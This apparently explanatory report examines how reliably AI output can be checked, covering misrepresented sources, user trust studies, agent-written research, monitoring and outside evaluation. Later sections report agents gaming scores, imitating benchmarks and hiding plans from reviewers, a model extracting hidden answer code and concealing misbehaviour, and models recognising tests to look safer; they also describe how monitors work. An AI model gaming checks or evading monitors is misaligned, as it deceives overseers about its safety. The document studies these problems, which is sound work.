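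Search mainly changes the kind of error to expect from an AI system. Once the system has fetched a real document, the reference will usually exist, but the system can still misreport what the document contains. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of court cases with AI errors fell in the second and third quarters of 2026, while a legal scholar was warning about risks other than invented material.

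### Real sources that do not support the claim

A person can check whether a source exists with one search, without understanding the subject, and a program can check thousands of references at a time by matching their titles to records. Checking whether the source supports the claim requires finding the relevant passage, understanding it, and comparing its scope with that of the sentence that cites it.

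Suppose a legal brief cites 30 decisions. A clerk who spends one minute on each can confirm in half an hour that they all exist. Checking that they support the brief's argument takes ten hours if the clerk needs 20 minutes per decision to read enough to know what the court held. This second check also requires legal training, because a sentence may appear in a decision only as a summary of an argument the court rejected.

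No check for invented references would catch the error in the dulaglutide summary, because the link to the trial would work and the title, authors and journal would be correct. The wording would not reveal the error either, since "is an effective and safe treatment option" would be normal in a summary of a trial that justified it. Readers can discover that a time limit or comparison group is missing only by opening the source.

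Counts of AI errors are likely to understate how often AI misrepresents real sources. The company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors from American court cases. Legal Reader reports that 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent were misdescriptions of real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. Opponents and judges find invented cases most easily, so the proportions among uncaught errors may be quite different. Zhao and colleagues believe that in science, real references that do not support the claim are more common than invented ones, though they did not count them.

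Using another language model to check claims against their sources would be cheaper than paying a clerk, and developers are working on such tools. But Zhao and colleagues warn that these tools may introduce their own biases. If both models tend to treat "worked in this trial" and "works" as equivalent, the second will miss the first one's mistake. Someone would have to test the second model on claims that people had already checked against the sources, including some that were only slightly too broad.

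A claim still needs support after a bad reference for it is removed. In the Oregon case, the lawyers deleted the invented decisions from their brief but kept the statements of law that relied on them. The judge refused to accept this as a correction. Without the references, a reader was even less likely to notice that nothing supported those statements.

An exact quotation makes checking easier. If an assistant supplies the sentence it relied on, a program can search the source for those words and detect a false quotation almost as easily as an invented title. A person still has to read the surrounding paragraph and decide whether the claim goes further than the quotation, but that takes a minute or two instead of twenty.

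## How users judge answers they have not checked

A reader who doesn't open the sources behind an AI system's answer can still judge whether it sounds right. If people were good at this, their impressions could replace a check with less effort. Lay readers are at a disadvantage, since even radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in their own field. Researchers have tested how well ordinary users do by showing them right and wrong answers and recording which ones they believed.

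### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers can measure confidence calibration in users as well as in AI systems. Suppose a user reads 100 answers from a chatbot. She is 90 per cent sure of each of 50 answers, and 35 of those are right. She is 60 per cent sure of each of the other 50, and 25 of those are right. Her confidence is 20 percentage points too high for the first group and 10 points too high for the second, so her average calibration error is 15 points.

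She could be well calibrated and still not know which answers to believe. The chatbot was right 60 times out of 100, so a second user who was 60 per cent sure of every answer would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which answers were wrong. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination. They pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the user was more confident in the right answer, counting ties as half. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The first user scores about 0.60 and the second 0.5.

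Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested three older models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model internally assigned to its answer, which chatbots do not normally display.

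The models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78. The participants scored only 0.59 to 0.60, about the same as the first user in the example. The models therefore contained information about their likely errors that readers could not get from the text.

Participants were also worse calibrated than the models, mainly because of overconfidence in the case of the exam questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. People used to better performance would have expected too much, which could explain some of the overconfidence but not the poor discrimination.

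In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them to spot errors. Participants' discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

### Advice on medical decisions

In ordinary use, people choose what to ask and can follow up on the answer, which might help them notice mistakes. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions, written by doctors, of medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to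 a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with chatbots, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming at least one relevant condition.

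Much of the loss occurred before users had an answer to judge. In a sample of 30 conversations, the researchers found 16 that began with a message missing important information. Seven of those users supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, compared with about 95 per cent when they were given the full description.

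Users were then only slightly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen blindly. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct, compared with 38.7 per cent of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a better method, holding back some information and later using it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

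All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions or give steadier advice. Higher exam scores would not show that they do. Bean and colleagues also gave the models medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent where its users had scored below 20. Tests with simulated patients in place of the participants did not predict the human results well either.

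### Explanations and sources

Developers can add material such as explanations and links to sources in the hope that users will judge answers better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both additions on 308 American adults. The researchers prepared responses using ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity, a search tool that also ran on GPT-4o. Participants saw a prepared response before answering each difficult factual question. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as the AI.

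| Included with the answer | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased it for right answers and reduced it by 10 points for wrong ones, as a useful aid should. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that benefit. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so worse ones might not have helped.

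Some explanations contained a clue that the answer was wrong. One response stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at only about half. When an explanation contradicted itself like this, agreement with the wrong answer fell from 83.3 to 69.7 per cent, so most participants still accepted it.

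Explanations had a similar effect in a more specialised task. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify data an AI system had extracted from documents, and found that explanations from a language model made people less likely to detect errors.

An explanation could instead give arguments for and against an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, half of which were answered wrongly. Participants who saw only the answer correctly judged whether it was right 53.8 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 58.3 per cent with an argument for the answer and 60.4 per cent with arguments for and against it.

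Participants also reached 60.4 per cent when they saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before its final answer. But the published figures imply that people accepted about 55 per cent of the wrong answers after reading the trace, compared with 47 per cent after reading both sides and 53 per cent with no explanation. Palod and colleagues therefore favour the two-sided version. Each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

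### Stated confidence and a first guess

An AI system could also warn users when it is unsure. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the exam questions did not. A warning does not give users a better answer, and when participants in the exam experiments rejected the model's answer, their own choice was right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on those questions.

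Warnings are only as reliable as the confidence estimates they are based on. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models were overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks, where users most need a warning, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

Users may also misunderstand confidence labels. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some thought the figure was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she would not need to.

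Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, showed 5,151 American adults one mock chatbot conversation each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Confidence labels and source icons slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but this effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the label. The experiment measured opinions of the chatbot rather than decisions, so a label could still affect what people do before they learn whether an answer is right.

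Another common proposal is to make users commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had all participants do this, and chatbots still persuaded many of them to abandon correct answers. Guessing first is therefore not a reliable defence. It may help somewhat, but the study could not measure the benefit because it had no comparison group that skipped the guess. Participants who were surer of their first answer were harder to persuade, which suggests that guessing first mainly protects people who already know something about the subject. Palod and colleagues cite research by Bo and colleagues in which interventions made people follow bad advice less often but did not make them better at deciding when to rely on a model.

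### Learning from experience

People learn which colleagues to trust by working with them, and they might learn whether to trust a chatbot in the same way. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false. It was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

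The table shows how often the model won participants over in the fifth conversation. With feedback, they learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Participants' first answer and feedback | Model previously right | Model previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

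Without feedback, four bad conversations did not affect participants' later decisions. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance. Participants who received feedback did learn, but a model that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61 per cent of those who were unsure. Trust was high from the first conversation, before the model had built up a good record, and participants lost it only when they saw evidence of errors.

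Participants were somewhat sensitive to the truth. In the first two experiments, on questions where people had felt sure of their first answer, the model persuaded 84 per cent of them when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent when it did not. It had no track record at that point. On the questions people knew least about, true arguments were no more persuasive than false ones. People can therefore spot some errors in subjects they know, but they often consult chatbots about unfamiliar ones.

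In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. GPT-5 won agreement in 83 per cent of conversations and the human advisers in 65 per cent. In the last conversation, human advisers won agreement 65 per cent of the time when they argued for the truth and 33 per cent when they argued for a falsehood. The gap was smaller for GPT-5 (78 against 63 per cent), though this difference between the two kinds of adviser could be due to chance. Human advisers did worst, at 26 per cent, when they defended a false answer they had earlier rejected. This is roughly what Fricker would expect of hearers who monitor speakers for insincerity, though the advisers may just have argued badly for something they didn't believe.

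An ordinary chatbot is not instructed to defend falsehoods, so these success rates do not show how often people believe its mistakes. The conversations were also short, averaging a little over a minute in the first experiment, and someone who used one system for months might notice contradictions that did not appear in five conversations. But longer use helps only if the user notices the errors, and many pieces of advice are never clearly shown to be right or wrong. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's career advice and fails to get a job cannot easily tell whether the advice was the reason.

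### How often people check

Users can get feedback by checking answers themselves, and most say they do. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 95 per cent reported verifying answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot supplied. When asked whether they often double-checked answers, respondents gave an average rating of 3.41 on a five-point scale.

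Records of what people do online suggest much less checking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 consenting American adults in March 2025. They made 12,593 different Google searches that produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary on 1 per cent of their visits to the results pages, although 88 per cent of the summaries cited at least three sources. They clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one.

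These figures do not prove that summaries stop people from checking. Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches, and people who ask a simple question may need nothing beyond the answer. The tracking covered only the first three links in each summary, and someone who doubted a summary could have run another search instead of opening a link. But people ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, so in at least those cases they did not immediately check the answer online.

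The survey and the browsing data can both be correct. A person who sees 100 summaries and opens the source of one can truthfully say that she sometimes checks. The two groups also differed, since the survey covered only regular users of AI, and it asked them about chatbots.

People check more when researchers are testing them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened at least one source in about 26 per cent of the tasks that offered any, but 189 of the 308 never opened one, and only 45 did so every time. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source got the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who did not. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference.

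Respondents to the survey were divided over whether they fact-checked only answers that seemed obviously false. Doing so saves time but misses false answers that seem plausible. In the previous month, 81 per cent of respondents had noticed inaccurate answers, and they may have missed others.

### The value of an impression

Iizuka calculated how well a recipient could filter AI output by assuming that the recipient judged 90 per cent of answers correctly. The experiments with real users suggest that people filter much less well. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and a reader judges them as well as the participants who saw DeepSeek's reasoning traces, who accepted 76 per cent of right answers and 55 per cent of wrong ones. The reader would accept 684 right answers and 55 wrong ones.

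About 93 per cent of the answers accepted by a user who judges them by impression are right, compared with 90 per cent if she had accepted everything. To get this small improvement, she rejected 216 correct answers. The participants faced problems they could not solve themselves, and a reader who knew the subject would do better. For a reader who does not know the subject, nearly all the reliability of her beliefs comes from the system, and her impression of an answer is too weak to count as a check.

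Experience could improve a user's judgement if she regularly found out which answers were wrong. When code written by a model fails, a programmer who runs it often finds out within seconds. A person who reads summaries gets no such signal unless she opens the sources. If she does this for one answer in 100, and the system is wrong one time in ten, she will find on average one error for every 1,000 answers she reads, and the developer may replace the model before she has read that many.

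## AI systems' reports on AI research and safety

Specialists should be better than lay users at judging AI output in their own field, especially on a question they have spent months studying. AI research is a good place to test this, because AI companies now have models run experiments, write up the results and assess other models. A company may rely on some of these results when deciding whether a new model is safe to release, and outsiders seldom have the access or computing power to repeat the work.

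### Research papers written by agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble the data it was designed for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and additional credit for other computing. Researchers who had worked on the papers marked the results.

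If the team had submitted the agents' papers to a conference instead, acceptance would have been limited evidence of their quality, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and conference reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept roughly a quarter of them.

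The personas paper received a 2 and the other paper a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Much of the work behind the papers was sound. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result they reported. The human researchers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own first ideas. Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' code and logs, and found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results to make a paper more attractive. Copies of the model that worked on parts of the task made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case.

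The problem was the agents' conclusions. They tested each idea on a small set of hand-picked or artificial data and dropped it if the test failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called "a huge leap" in his review. The dulaglutide summary similarly turned a limited result into a general claim. A reader who reran the agent's code would get the same numbers and might not notice that they didn't support the conclusion.

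The agents had other AI systems review their drafts. One reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The stricter reviewer was right about both papers, but a program that rejected every paper would have been right too, so the reviewer would have to be tested on good papers as well to see whether it can tell them from bad ones.

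Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. They have released the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others can judge. When they repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, most of the same problems appeared, though that agent did find real data to work with. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

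### Research that a benchmark can score

Agents have done better on problems where a test measures their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, had agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of smaller language models. This is a problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Researchers already measure these with benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a fixed scoring method.

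Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. It then shared the result with the other four and tried again.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved. If a model behaved well on 60 per cent of a benchmark before training and 80 per cent afterwards, its score on that benchmark was (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so an agent could not get a good score by improving on one benchmark alone. With two benchmarks, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so gains of 0.5 and 0.32 give 0.4. Gains of 0.5 and 0 give zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.25.

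The agents never saw the test questions and did not know that each behaviour had a further, hidden benchmark. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change once the results came in. The researchers rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten behaviours, the agents' leading method improved the model's result on the hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. This is much better evidence than a polished paper, because the improvement was measured on tasks the agents had not seen. But when agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, which suggests they had improved the score more than the behaviour.

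Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, allowing each up to eight hours. The 30 proposals covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents found a better-scoring method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers could not try an idea, see its score and revise it, as the agents did about 150 times. The human proposals were also easy to beat on three of the seven behaviours, because none scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

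Picking the best of many scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest score will typically be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent for alignment on Petri, an automated audit that places a model in difficult situations and checks for bad behaviour. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 per cent. The main study had used Petri as a separate test of the finished methods, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so the 65 per cent is weaker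 evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

The largest gap is that agents can only work this way on failures for which somebody has written a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) covers the rest of alignment research, which includes vaguer tasks that people find hard to supervise. Researchers who cannot find a way to align a new system at least know that they have failed. It would be more dangerous if AI-produced research looked convincing but contained systematic errors that neither people nor agents noticed, because developers would then be confident that a system was safe when it was not. This could happen even if no AI system was trying to sabotage the research.

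### Models as monitors and judges

Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 both to run the agents and to supervise them. One copy read each method's code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Another compared the code with the agent's written description. After each run, a monitor searched the full record for suspected cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases it flagged. Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent.

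In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The researchers excluded all 39 methods, only one of which had reached the top three for its behaviour. The 2.4 per cent rate includes only detected cheating, so the true rate may be higher. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on high scores might manipulate the evaluation itself.

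Developers say they use models in this role mainly because of the quantity of material. The agents proposed far more methods than people could have checked by rerunning them, and the records were too long for even a model to read at once. Anthropic's everyday operations produce much more material. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitor examined every action before the agent could carry it out, making more than a billion decisions that month. At ten seconds each, a billion decisions would take a person about 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for some 17,000 people.

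The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, but people reviewed only about 50 of the most serious cases. These figures don't measure how much the monitors missed. A missed cancer is usually found later, but a harmful change to research code may never be, so the developer has to plant known bad actions and count how many the monitor catches. Researchers in a field called AI control test monitoring this way, using models that simulate a badly behaved system.

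Such tests matter even more when the monitor and the agent are copies of one model. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* describes a study of more than 130 models in which models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for real differences in performance. The study dates from early 2025, and newer judges may be more or less biased. A judge from a different developer might show less of this bias.

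### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has also used its own models to rate how much of the company's research and development they do. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 an AI system does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads". *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, an Engadget article, explains that this means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

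The index put 26 per cent of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The ratings came from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic had already explained in *When AI builds itself* that it turned to internal evidence because public benchmarks show a lot about what models can do but cannot show how much they are speeding up AI development.

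For a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed its staff instead. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian non-profit, reviewed the section on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the wording might have influenced the answers. Its earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Model ratings based on records avoid some of these problems, but they depend on what employees happened to write down.

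The index measures who did the work, not its quality. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did nearly all of their work from a high-level question, yet they produced two papers that experts rejected. A figure of 26 per cent also does not mean that research went 26 per cent faster, because the AI-led tasks may have been unimportant or needed extensive correction.

If the rating model always overrated Claude slightly, its ratings could still show a trend, because the same error would affect both months. A small constant bias would not easily explain a rise from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent. But the ratings could rise if employees started to mention Claude more often in their messages, or if Anthropic changed the rating model between the two dates. A simple test would be to choose a few hundred tasks at random, ask the people who did them and an outsider to rate each one separately,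 and compare their ratings with the model's.

Anthropic says Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI R&D work, and it proposed that developers have a third party validate such measurements. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. METR's later investigation at Anthropic also found that AI was speeding up the company's research. This supports the direction of the trend, but METR measured something different, so its finding cannot confirm the 26 per cent figure.

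### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and got three very different results from the same data, depending on how it treated cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
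|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | |

METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

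How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a test has ten tasks that would each take a person 30 hours, and a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If the evaluators count cheating as failure, the model succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so its time horizon is less than 30 hours. If they count it as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer than 30 hours. If they exclude the four tasks on which it cheated, it succeeds on three of the remaining six, or 50 per cent, and the horizon is about 30 hours.

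METR wanted to know how well the model would do if it followed the rules, but none of the three methods shows this. Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a figure, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a weakness in the test. Leaving those tasks out removes some of the most informative ones, since they were long. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares them to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot woman and over 3,000 when she puts on boots.

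The reference standard is partly at fault here. A thermometer in an ice bath can get the right answer only by responding to the temperature, but a model that can read the scoring program can get a high score without solving the task. A hidden test can also reject a correct solution because the program doesn't use a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. Neither fault is visible from the score alone, so someone has to read individual attempts to find them.

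A test may also be too easy to measure a system's full ability. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks. The test could show that the model's ability was high but not how high, like a thermometer whose scale stops at 40 degrees.

METR had no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. From these it concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model did not reach even the lower "High" threshold. METR's conclusion is consistent with that claim but does not confirm it.

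### Models that recognise a test

A technician who calibrates a thermometer can assume that it will respond to the same temperature in the same way when it is back in use, but testing a language model may change its behaviour. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol produced reasoning about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation.

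Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 per cent of its ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2 per cent. If a later version recognises nine tests in ten, they will measure 0.4 per cent, although its behaviour in ordinary use has not changed. The drop would look like a real improvement in a safety report, and more tests of the same kind would give the same result.

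Developers can look for this problem while they train a model. In the experiments with Sonnet 5 and the larger open models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made the model more likely to recognise an evaluation. This precaution depends on measuring that awareness. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated. They thought concealment was becoming impractical with capable models, and being open also let them explain exactly what they wanted. The risk was smaller in their study because they wanted to see the agents' best work, and an agent has no obvious way to look more capable than it is without cheating. The risk is greater in safety tests because evaluators want to know what a model will do when nobody is testing it.

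Evaluators can also read a model's reasoning traces. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its traces, because such training might encourage the model to hide its intentions. Traces can be incomplete even without such training, so a harmless-looking trace is weaker evidence than an incriminating one.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults, which included concealing misbehaviour, were fairly obvious. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch these, it would probably also catch more serious tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems to distinguish such models from well-behaved ones, because tests before release are not enough.

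### What outside evaluators can see

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that most of what the public knows about advanced AI and its risks comes from the companies that build it, and that the Trump administration has encouraged these companies to police themselves. Outside evaluators can check some of the companies' claims, but what they can check and publish depends on their agreement with each company.

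| | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact information that was not public |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | No standard yet |

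METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. METR said it understood the review to be about confidential information and that it had not changed any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Much of the evidence about the model's behaviour inside OpenAI consisted of incidents that the company had found and chosen to share. METR could assess those incidents, but it had to take OpenAI's word that there were no other important ones.

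METR had much more access at Anthropic, where it examined internal data and interviewed employees over about eleven weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI assistance was responsible for much of the change. METR's range was wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

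According to the same commentary, the acceleration is much less clear in released models alone, and including results for Anthropic's unreleased models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Nobody outside the company could have made that correction from public information.

Readers of METR's report could not see all of the evidence either. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had redacted a lot because the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In an explanation reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, but that Anthropic had removed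 much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

For the public, METR's conclusion is therefore testimony from a well-informed source. It is better than the company's word alone, because METR could have disagreed, as it had over the risk report in May. But some of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and METR's staff disagreed about parts of it. An outside statistician could not try another interpretation without the data that Anthropic had withheld.

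Anthropic's pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company may lead to a more permanent arrangement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge in September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would offer similar access. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as a partner in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and said the evaluators could watch models during training, follow decisions and talk to employees. They would also test models and safeguards and could report incidents, while Anthropic would remain responsible for the safety of its models.

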